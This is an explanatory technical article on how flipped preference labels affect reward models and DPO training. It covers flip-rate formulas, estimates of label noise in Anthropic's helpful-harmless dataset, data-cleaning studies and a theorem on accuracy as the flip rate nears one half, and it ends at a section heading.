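# Learning from preference labels with high flip rates

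## How preference labels train a model, and what a flip does

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers of language models collect many of these labels because most people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one. Training then moves the model towards the kind of answer that people chose. Some labels are flips, which record the opposite of the annotator's true preference because the annotator lost focus or hit the wrong key, for example. The flip rate, written ε, is the share of labels that are flips. The damage from flips depends mostly on how close ε is to one half.

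### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Contractors watched two video clips of one to two seconds each and marked the better one, called a tie, or said the pair couldn't be compared. They took three to five seconds per query on average.

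With language models, people compare two written answers instead of two clips. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one generated with access to their personal memories and one without. They chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, 148 were ties. The study trained its reward model on only the 291 pairs with a clear preference and reduced each judgment to a single bit, the side the participant chose.

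To turn such bits into a score, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a reward r, a number nobody observes directly, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 0.73 chance, a difference of 2.20 gives it 0.90, and a difference of 5 gives it 0.993. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The reward difference can also be calculated from the probability p that an option is preferred, because it equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

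A reward model is a network trained on preference labels to give each answer a score, r. For a prompt x, where the label marks answer w as better than answer l, training minimises −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), averaged over the labels, where σ is the logistic function. The difference in scores is called the margin, and each label pushes its own margin up. If 90 of 100 labels on nearly the same comparison favour A and 10 favour B, the pushes balance when A scores 2.20 higher than B. The loss depends only on differences in scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

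Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

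Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the penalised objective: its best solution π multiplies the reference model's probability π₀ for each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

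The last term is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference between two answers to one prompt, and there the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

L = −log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)] ).

The whole expression inside σ is DPO's margin. It measures how much training has raised the recorded winner's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same quantity for the recorded loser.

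Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO loss weights each label's pull on the model by σ(−margin), which is large when the model ranks the pair against the label. Suppose the model has correctly learned to favour A over B by 3. A correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.05, while a flipped one has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as much. The ordinary reward-model loss has the same form, so it weights labels the same way.

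### What a flip rate does to a preference

The simplest account of flips has two steps. A person forms a true preference, and then something reverses the record with probability ε, whatever the content of the comparison. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this account, with ε below one half. Let p be the true chance of preferring A. The record can read "A" in two ways: the person preferred A and no flip occurred, with probability (1 − ε)p, or the person preferred B and a flip occurred, with probability ε(1 − p). Added together, these give the chance q that the record favours A:

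q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips therefore multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, which is zero at ε = ½ and negative above it.

Take a comparison in which people truly prefer A 90% of the time.

| Flip rate ε | Chance q that the record favours A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
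| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.20 |

The right-hand column is the margin a model learns if training does not correct for flips. (It is a coincidence that 0.66 appears twice in the row for 0.3.) At ε = 0.3 the model still favours A, but by less than a third of the correct margin. At 0.5 it favours neither, and at 0.7 it favours B by the same margin as it favoured A at 0.3. Uniform flips therefore weaken a preference when their rate is below one half, erase it at one half and reverse it above. These values assume unlimited data. With a finite dataset, the number of labels needed to detect the remaining preference rises steeply near one half.

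Flips reduce the margins of strong preferences the most. However obvious a comparison is, q cannot rise above 1 − ε, so at a flip rate of 0.3 no margin can exceed 0.85. A preference that holds 99% of the time has true log-odds of 4.60 but recorded log-odds of 0.83, only slightly more than the 0.66 recorded for the 90% preference. The two stay in the same order, but most of the difference between them is lost. Chowdhury and colleagues identify the gap between recorded and true log-odds as the bias that a corrected loss has to remove.

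*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) uses two further consequences of the formula in estimating a flip rate from experts' choices between crystals. First, when p is one half, q is one half for every ε, so flips on a true toss-up do no harm, but the labels on such pairs can't be used to estimate the flip rate. Second, swapping p for 1 − p and ε for 1 − ε leaves q unchanged, so a reward with 30% flips and the opposite reward with 70% flips fit the same labels equally well. Because of this sign ambiguity, the rate is identifiable (determined by the data, given enough of it) only if one assumes in advance that it is below one half.

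A label chosen at random is right half the time, so if a share s of the labels is random, the flip rate ε is s/2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on entirely random labels (ε = ½) scored 0.532 on RewardBench, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.757 with half the labels random and 0.843 with no added noise. The labels were grades of preference rather than plain choices, so half-random labels match a flip rate of one quarter only in their direction.

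### Close calls, mistakes and different opinions

A label can favour the worse answer without being a flip. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a careful person may pick either one, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving the better answer a probability such as 0.6 of being preferred. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from the model's probabilities differed from the noiseless label in 33.6% of 300,000 cases, with no flips added. These contrary labels fall mostly on close comparisons, so they don't put a ceiling on the margins. Someone who counted them as flips would put the flip rate at about a third and wrongly expect a low ceiling on every margin.

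Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing the worse answer falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but real people still make mistakes on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) also separated random mistakes from errors that depend on the reward gap when they designed the simulated teachers in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. One setting controls how closely a teacher's choices follow the reward, and another reverses the choice with probability ε. The two algorithms they tested often did poorly with either kind of error, even at ε = 0.1.

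The causes of wrong labels are less well documented than one might expect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists distraction and deliberate tampering. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read and found that they tend to skip the later part of an answer. In the same data, people who read less of an answer did not disagree with others more, even though skipping text seems an obvious source of error.

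Annotators can also disagree because their opinions differ, rather than because the pair is close or someone made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand. Taste in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and prompts with more than one fair reading played a part in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which some annotators miss or take less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%. So most of the disagreement they found came from differences in what people like.

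The flip formula assumes a single p behind every label, so it can't represent annotators who hold different preferences. If 60% of annotators firmly want short answers and 40% firmly want long ones, their pooled labels give a margin of 0.41 in favour of short, the same margin as if every annotator slightly preferred short answers. If a developer treats the majority view as the true preference, 40% of the labels count as flips even though no annotator made a mistake. A flip rate always depends on whose preference counts as the true one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats variation from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise to remove, and variation from beliefs and experience as signal to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models in commercial use, compared reward models trained on pairs where three annotators agreed with models trained on one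 annotator's label picked at random, and found that the less agreed-upon labels could also guide training well.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers express no preference at all, and that people give them only because the form requires a choice. Other answers reflect preferences formed on the spot and influenced by wording or order. Leaving out the annotators with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts they studied. They grant that choosing between two concrete answers is often simpler than judging values in the abstract, and that many such labels probably rest on stable preferences. But when a person has no preference, there is no true label to flip, and the answer is better described as a coin toss.

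### Uneven flips, and two error rates together

Under uniform flips, every comparison has the same probability of being flipped. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption ungrounded for real annotation and let ε vary with the comparison, estimating it from features such as answer length. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives each comparison two flip rates, one for each direction. Flips can also depend on the annotator. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes one model in which each annotator has their own probability, 1 − ε, of reporting the label that fits the shared scores.

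The average flip rate doesn't show whether the model will learn some preferences backwards. If every comparison has a 20% chance of being flipped, the model learns weaker preferences, but none are reversed. If one third of the comparisons have a 60% flip rate and the rest have no flips, the average is still 20%, but the model learns the wrong preferences on that third.

Often two sources of error act on the same comparison. If they err independently, at rates a and b, exactly one of them errs with probability

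a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

Experimenters who reverse labels on purpose need to account for the mistakes already in their dataset. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and they reverse a random 30%. The share of wrong labels is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%. It is lower than the 50% you would get by adding the two rates, because 6% of the labels are flipped twice and end up correct. With any number of independent sources of flips, the overall flip rate stays below one half as long as each source's rate is below one half.

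The rule also predicts how often two people disagree when both sometimes err about the same right answer, and Okabe and colleagues apply it to pairs of experts. It works for one person asked twice, too. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 51, or 68%. Counting the other 32% as reversals and setting 2a(1 − a) = 0.32 gives an error rate a of 20% per answer. That rate includes close calls as well as slips. People repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, though with 46 and 29 comparisons the difference could be chance. An a of 80% solves the equation just as well, so disagreement alone cannot show whether people are mostly right or mostly wrong. The rule also assumes that errors are independent. Someone who misreads an answer the same way on both days makes the same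 wrong choice twice, which counts as agreement, and two experts who both tend to err on the hard comparisons will disagree less often than their error rates predict.

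## How many labels are wrong in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset

The flip rate of a real preference dataset is hard to establish because nobody has the true preferences to check the labels against. The standard example is the helpful-harmless dataset (HH), which Anthropic collected in 2021 and 2022. Papers often state that over a quarter of its labels are noise.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the dataset was built. Crowd workers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two answers, and the conversation continued from it. In the helpfulness task they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so training for harmlessness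 treats the answer they picked as the worse one. The workers made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

The workers mostly used their own idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Bai and colleagues selected workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and never filtered them on label quality, but left out every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest preference option. This should have removed many close comparisons.

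### What 63% agreement implies

Afterwards the researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves. They agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time on average, which they call poor. (Labellers at OpenAI agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in a similar project.)

If both groups err independently at the same rate a, solving 2a(1 − a) = 0.37 as before gives a = 24.5%. The same calculation with the OpenAI figure gives 16%.

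The calculation assumes that researchers and workers err equally often. If the researchers never erred, the workers' error rate would be the full 37%, and if the researchers erred 10% of the time, it would be 34%. The calculation also assumes that their errors are independent. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, yet workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A researcher who also doesn't click on the link will make the same error and agree with the worker.

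The sample is also small. With only 320 comparisons, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 68%, which corresponds to an error rate from about 30% down to 20%. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was a poor one, because their reward model predicted its labels several percentage points less accurately than those of the full test set.

Close calls are a bigger problem. If nobody ever made a mistake, but 75.5% of people preferred one answer and the rest preferred the other on every comparison, two people would still agree 63% of the time, by the same equation. So the agreement figure alone is compatible with a flip rate of zero.

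More labels on the same comparisons would help separate these explanations, especially if the same person answered twice, but HH has one label per comparison. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this as typical of the data available to researchers, who then treat disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found similarly low agreement outside HH, 62.7% between people on 500 comparisons, though its annotators could also answer "equal", so the formula for two options doesn't apply.

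### Using reward models to find the flips

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for wrong labels without asking people to relabel the data. They trained ten reward models on the same HH data, shuffled differently each time, and sorted the pairs by the ten models' average margin.

The average margin was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the models preferred the recorded loser despite having trained on the opposite label. This can happen because a reward model that hasn't memorised its data fits patterns shared by many comparisons, and those patterns can outweigh a label that conflicts with them. The average margin was 9.16 for a pair in which a refusal to give out a singer's home address beat an answer that supplied one. It was 0.0027 for a pair in which someone asked for help with a running routine and both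 answers were clarifying questions.

The 25% is the ten models' combined error rate on their own training data, so it depends on how they were trained as well as on the labels. If the models had trained long enough to memorise every label, every margin would be positive and the estimate would be zero. A perfect reward model would give too high an estimate, because its margin would be negative on every close call where the annotator happened to pick the slightly worse answer. Such labels made up a third of the data in the simulation described earlier, which had no added flips.

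Wang and colleagues checked the ranking against GPT-4's judgments on held-out comparisons. GPT-4 picked the recorded winner in 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 95.6% of those with the highest. The ranking therefore helps predict which labels another judge would dispute.

They next split the training data into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a separate reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two had about 50% accuracy, and the other six were useful. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, accuracy improved markedly. They took this as confirmation that many of those labels were wrong.

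That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection largely guarantees it. The lowest groups contain pairs where models trained on all the data predict the opposite of the label. A new model trained only on those pairs will tend to learn the opposite of what the full dataset teaches, and reversing the labels undoes this. The same would happen if the labels honestly reflected a minority's preferences. If three quarters of annotators prefer long answers and one quarter prefer short ones, the method will pick out the labels of those who prefer short answers, and a model trained on those labels will fail on a validation set where most people prefer long ones.

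Another of the paper's results supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues also trained on the whole dataset, with and without correcting the suspect labels. The models trained on uncorrected labels did better on the original validation labels, while those trained on corrected labels performed more consistently across that set and two others that used GPT-4's judgements. The researchers attribute the uncorrected models' lead to overfitting to noise, but random flips in the training data can't help a model predict new labels. If the lead is real, some of the suspect labels follow a pattern that recurs in the validation set, such as a shared taste or bias.

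Reinforcement learning was more stable with the corrected reward models. GPT-4-turbo judged the resulting language models clearly less harmful, though the gain in helpfulness was smaller.

### What later cleaning studies found

A detector trained on HH can learn HH's biases, so *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight high-scoring reward models trained by other groups and counted, for each pair of responses, how many of them preferred the recorded winner.

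| Outside models that match the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All of HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The top two rows add up to just under 26%, which is a second source of the phrase "over 25%". The figure depends on how many models must disagree with a label before it counts as wrong. Counting only the labels that no model matched would give 7%, and counting every label that at least one model opposed would give 63%.

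Yeh and colleagues then had three people relabel 40 comparisons from each row, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Of the no-match labels that these annotators also opposed, they judged 64% to be plain mislabelling. In one example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The recorded winner suggests talking to the dog to find out what it needs, and the loser suggests a bed and toys. The other 36% had causes such as different criteria for a good answer, or two answers that were both harmful or both irrelevant. If the sample is representative, plain mistakes in the no-match group make up at most 5% of HH. Other groups will also contain some, but Yeh and colleagues don't give a rate for them.

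In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate ambiguous pairs from reversed ones. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer was better, ignoring the original label. They called the label "opposite" if at least three runs contradicted it and "vague" if the runs split evenly. They put toxic, duplicate and empty answers in separate categories. The design is sensible, but four runs are too few to identify most ambiguous pairs. If GPT-4 chose at random on a pair, the runs would split evenly only 37.5% of the time, and the label would count as "opposite" 31% of the time.

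The highest estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used Cleanlab, a general tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of HH, compared with 3.58% of HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. But the HH count covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons, so Cleanlab seems to have classified each answer separately as good or bad. A poor answer that beat a worse one would then look mislabelled even though the comparison is correct, so the 38.97% shouldn't be read as a flip rate.

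If suspect labels are flipped, reversing them should help more than deleting them, because reversing a flipped label corrects it. Yeh and Li (2025) compared the two approaches in *Clean First, Align Later* as part of PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They cleaned the data, trained the language model Llama3-8B on it with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Without cleaning, the average score on HH was 6.00.

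| How the method finds suspect labels in HH | Score after removing them | Score after reversing them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average margins of models trained on HH | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| GPT-4o prefers the recorded loser | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| More than half of six outside reward models prefer the loser | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| All six outside reward models prefer the loser | 6.28 | 6.84 |

When Yeh and Li reversed labels by the method of Wang and colleagues, the model turned out worse than with no cleaning, even though they tried four shares of the data and reported the best result. Wang and colleagues had tested how well a reward model predicted preferences, whereas Yeh and Li tested the answers of a language model. Yeh and Li also trained their model to imitate the responses labeled as preferred before DPO, so reversing a label changed the text it imitated.

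The share of suspect labels that are wrong explains much of the table. If that share is w, reversing them all leaves 1 − w wrong, so reversal beats doing nothing only when w is above one half. Removal leaves no wrong labels in that group but also discards some good data. On HH, reversal came out ahead only when all six outside models opposed the label, which is where w is probably highest. Across the four datasets, removal generally did better. Yeh and Li inspected 50 suspect comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Many had bad prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any data about them, and some of the labels were correct.

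Better results after cleaning don't prove that the discarded labels were wrong. One method in the benchmark selects the 6,000 prompts that cover the most topics and intentions, without using the labels. On HH, the resulting model scored 6.72, and GPT-4o rated its answers as good as or better than those of the model trained on the uncleaned data in 76% of cases, the highest rate of any method on that dataset.

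Yeh and Li report that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, and that this fits the known amount of noise in the helpful-harmless dataset (HH). The HH scores support this only weakly. With removal by average margin, the score was 6.14 after removing 10% of the data, 5.93 after 20%, 6.33 after 30% and 6.06 after 40%, and removing 20% did slightly worse than removing nothing. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without a ground truth for the labels, they can't tell how many errors a method misses or how many correct labels it flags.

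### Disagreement without error

All of these methods count a label as suspect when it disagrees with another judgement. The main objection is that people often disagree because their tastes differ or the prompt is unclear, as Zhang and colleagues found, not because anyone made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models' margins were about as large on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label rather than on the majority's. One large public model gave the higher-scoring answer an average 84% chance of winning where annotators agreed, and 76% where most of them had called a tie. A label that many people would endorse can therefore have a strongly negative margin, so such a margin doesn't always indicate a mistake.

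People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets of 0-to-100 ratings for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Ratings on a long scale probably vary more than choices between two answers, like those in HH, so these figures don't apply to it directly.

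In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Adding more labels from the same people would not remove that difference, so this inconsistency does not average out as random flips would.

Despite this objection, some labels are wrong by the annotator's own standard. A worker who wants an honest answer but picks one with an invented link has made a mistake. One annotator in Ghafouri and colleagues' data rated a reply that merely repeated the prompt 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, and presumably gave the 47 without reading the reply properly. It's hard to see how a difference in values could explain that. Mistakes are easier to isolate when annotators share a criterion, as the materials scientists in Okabe and colleagues' study did, than when each uses their own, as Bai and colleagues' workers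 did.

### What "over 25% noise" can mean

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write that HH "contains more than 25% of noise", citing both Wang's and Yeh's groups. This is accurate if "noise" means labels that conflict with what reward models learn, either from HH as a whole or from other data. Two different methods put the share of such labels at about a quarter, and Hölder-DPO, a training method that also estimates the flip rate, gives 0.25 as well. These estimates are useful for judging how well HH's labels can be predicted.

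The hand-checked evidence for plain mistakes covers only a few percent of Anthropic's helpful-harmless (HH) dataset, so it doesn't establish that a quarter of the labels are mistakes. The true share could be well above a few percent, but no study has asked HH's workers the same questions again.

The 25% figure also can't mean that labels were flipped uniformly at that rate, at least for the helpfulness comparisons. If labels are flipped uniformly at rate ε, they must contradict any independent judge at least a share ε of the time, however obvious the comparison. The eight outside models in the study by Yeh and colleagues can serve as that judge if none of them had trained on HH's labels. They agreed unanimously on 49.2% of the helpfulness comparisons, and the label contradicted their unanimous choice on 6.8% of all helpfulness comparisons. The label was therefore contradicted in 14% of the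 unanimous cases, and a uniform flip rate couldn't be higher than that. Entering ε = 0.25 into a correction designed for uniform flips would overcorrect the helpfulness labels. For harmlessness, the same calculation gives 26%, which is compatible with a flip rate of 25%. But the relabelling found many harmlessness pairs in which both answers were bad, and a contradicted label on those pairs may not be a mistake.

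## Accuracy as the flip rate approaches one half

With unlimited data, uniform flips don't reverse any preference as long as ε is below one half. In a real dataset of a few thousand labels, a high flip rate may leave a preference too weak to distinguish from chance variation. Im and Li worked out how accuracy falls in that case. Their main theorem gives conditions under which a model trained on partly flipped labels still ranks almost every new comparison correctly.

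### Two clusters on a sphere

A language model converts a prompt into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and its final layer converts the embedding into a probability for each possible next token. The theorem covers training only the final layer. Every comparison is between the same two one-token answers, such as "yes" and "no". The first answer is right for half of the prompts (the positive ones) and the second is right for the rest, so learning the preferences means learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. This task is far simpler than judging two essays, which makes the mathematics manageable.

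Im and Li assume that all embeddings have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, with positive prompts scattered around one central direction and negative prompts around another. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a bell curve. Its density at a point x is proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the central direction and κ sets how tightly the points cluster around it. The same κ gives more scatter in higher dimensions, so the theorem uses the rescaled concentration γ = 2κ/d, where d is the embedding dimension. The angle between the two central directions is 2φ.

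The sphere is a reasonable choice because models like Llama rescale their embeddings to nearly equal length. In Llama-3.1-8B, on the datasets used later in the paper, the average length was 139.6 with a standard deviation of about 1. The embeddings had an average cosine of 0.956 with the mean of their own cluster, so the clusters are tight. But two tight clusters can still lie close together if all the embeddings share one large component.

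Im and Li also limit the number of training steps, because developers usually stop fine-tuning early to avoid overfitting. This makes flips easier to analyse. A DPO model starts out identical to its reference model, so every margin is zero and every label has the same weight in the gradient, σ(0) = ½. Flipped labels get much more weight than correct ones only after the model has learned large margins.

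### What the theorem guarantees

The risk is the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly, judged against the true preferences. For N labels with uniform flips, the theorem states that with probability of at least roughly 1 − 4/N,

risk ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

whenever

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N).

Here c is a constant, and C depends on the angle between the clusters and on how far training has gone.

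The bound on the risk doesn't contain the flip rate ε. Flips matter only through the second condition, which requires ε to be a certain distance below one half. That distance shrinks as the dataset grows, since √(log N / N) is 0.062 for 2,000 labels and 0.0037 for a million. Concentration has a large effect on the bound. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is 0.47 at γ = 1/8, where the bound guarantees very little, and 0.00004 at γ = 1/2.

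A second part of the theorem shows that the risk, averaged over all the datasets that could have been drawn, is exactly one half at ε = ½, the same as guessing. The curve of risk against ε also has an inflection point there, so accuracy falls almost linearly as ε approaches ½.

The theorem is useful for understanding the shape of the curve, but not for calculating how many labels a project needs. Its full conditions require cos φ to be below 0.2, which puts the two central directions more than 157° apart. They also require tan φ to be at most √(log N). Both conditions can hold only if log N is above 24, which means more than 26 billion labels.

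### Why a large share of flips does so little harm

At the start of training, the final layer moves in the direction of a sum that adds the embedding of every prompt whose label favours the first answer and subtracts the embedding of every prompt whose label favours the second. A flipped label gives its prompt's embedding the wrong sign. In each cluster, a share 1 − ε of the embeddings has the right sign and a share ε has the wrong one, so on average flips shrink the sum to 1 − 2ε of its original length without changing its direction.

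Chance variation can still change the direction the model learns. Im and Li use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, to show that this variation is of order √(log N / N). The model learns nearly the right direction as long as the remaining pull is well above that, which is why the theorem requires the flip rate to be a certain distance from one half.

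The proof has two remaining parts. First, over a limited number of training steps, the boundary between the two answers turns only a small angle from its position after the first training step. Second, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the points in a cluster lie at almost the same angle from its centre, so the chance that a point falls on the wrong side of the boundary decreases exponentially with the dimension d.

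The published proof underestimates how much sideways scatter remains after the embeddings are averaged. It bounds the length of this remainder by 4/N, or 0.002 for 2,000 labels, but the average of n independent random directions has a length of about 1/√n, or about 0.03 for the 1,000 prompts in each cluster. The corrected figure is still smaller than √(log N / N), so the theorem should keep its form with different constants.

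The argument requires little of the loss function beyond an initial gradient in the right direction and limited curvature, so it applies to a family of methods. Besides DPO, Im and Li tested IPO, which penalises the squared distance between the margin and ½, and SLiC, which pushes the margin up only until it reaches 1.

### The mirror image above one half

Suppose someone trains one model on a dataset and a second on the same dataset with every label reversed. Both models start with margins of zero, so their first updates are equal and opposite. The models then fit their own labels equally well, so each label has the same weight in both runs and the next updates are opposite too. By the end of training, the two models have opposite margins on every new comparison, so one is right exactly where the other is wrong.

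A flip rate of 0.8 produces any given dataset exactly as often as a flip rate of 0.2 produces its reversal. Averaged over datasets, this gives

risk(1 − ε) = 1 − risk(ε).

If a model would be 95% accurate at a flip rate of 0.2, it would be 5% accurate at 0.8. At ε = ½, the risk is one half, and this symmetry means the inflection point is also there. The formula for recorded preferences already implied the symmetry for unlimited data. Im and Li extend it to a dataset of any size and to any stage of training.

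Labels with an 80% flip rate therefore contain as much information as labels with a 20% flip rate. Because of the sign ambiguity, however, a developer can use that information only if they know from another source that the rate is above one half.

The symmetry is exact only when the embeddings stay fixed. If the whole network trains, reversing the labels still reverses the first update, but later updates change the embeddings, so the two models can stop being exact opposites.

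### How many more labels a high flip rate requires

Solving the theorem's condition for N shows that the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from a logarithmic factor. The square arises because flips multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, while chance variation in the recorded share falls only as 1/√N. If the distance halves, the variation must halve too, which takes four times as many labels.

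| Flip rate ε | Remaining signal, 1 − 2ε | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

The number of labels needed stays modest over most of the range of flip rates, then climbs very fast near one half. Raising the flip rate from 0.45 to 0.49 multiplies the number needed by 25, the same factor as going from no flips to a rate of 0.4.

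A single comparison can require quite few labels. If people truly prefer A 90% of the time, the recorded share is 70% at ε = 0.25, and about 21 labels put it two standard errors above an even split. At ε = 0.45 the recorded share is 54%, and about 620 labels are needed. At ε = 0.49 about 15,600 are needed. With no flips a handful would be enough, so the number of labels needed relative to clean labels can be somewhat higher than in the table.

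The same square appears in the theory of classification with wrong labels, which goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988). According to the central formula in Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a model with true error rate e disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)e, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.45, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels 45.5% and 46% of the time. The better model still has the lower disagreement rate, but the difference shrinks from five percentage points to half a point.

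Diochnos also proves how many labels are enough to choose a good model from a list of H candidates, provided that one of them is perfect. To end up with a true error rate below a, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

2 ln(2H/δ) / (a²(1 − 2ε)²)

labels and pick the candidate that disagrees with the fewest. For 1,000 candidates, an error rate below 5% and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 8,500 labels without flips and about 850,000 at ε = 0.45.

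The perfect candidate disagrees with the labels only where they are flipped, so with enough data the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates approaches the flip rate ε. A developer who knows only that ε is below one half can use this to find a safe upper limit for it, by trying 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on until some candidate's disagreement rate is clearly below the limit. On real preference labels, the estimate of ε would be too high, because even a perfect reward model disagrees with some labels where the two responses are close in quality.

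A cleverer training method can't escape the cost near one half. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, studied flips that protect annotators: a random process reverses each answer with a known probability, so that nobody can tell from the record what a person really chose. They proved a lower limit on the error of any method that estimates a Bradley-Terry reward from such labels, when the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. Written in terms of the flip rate, the squared error is at least of order

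(k/N) · (1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²).

When the flip rate ε is near one half, the second term dominates, and N must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)² to keep the error fixed. A loss corrected for the known flip rate matches this limit up to constant factors.

### Simulated clusters and Llama

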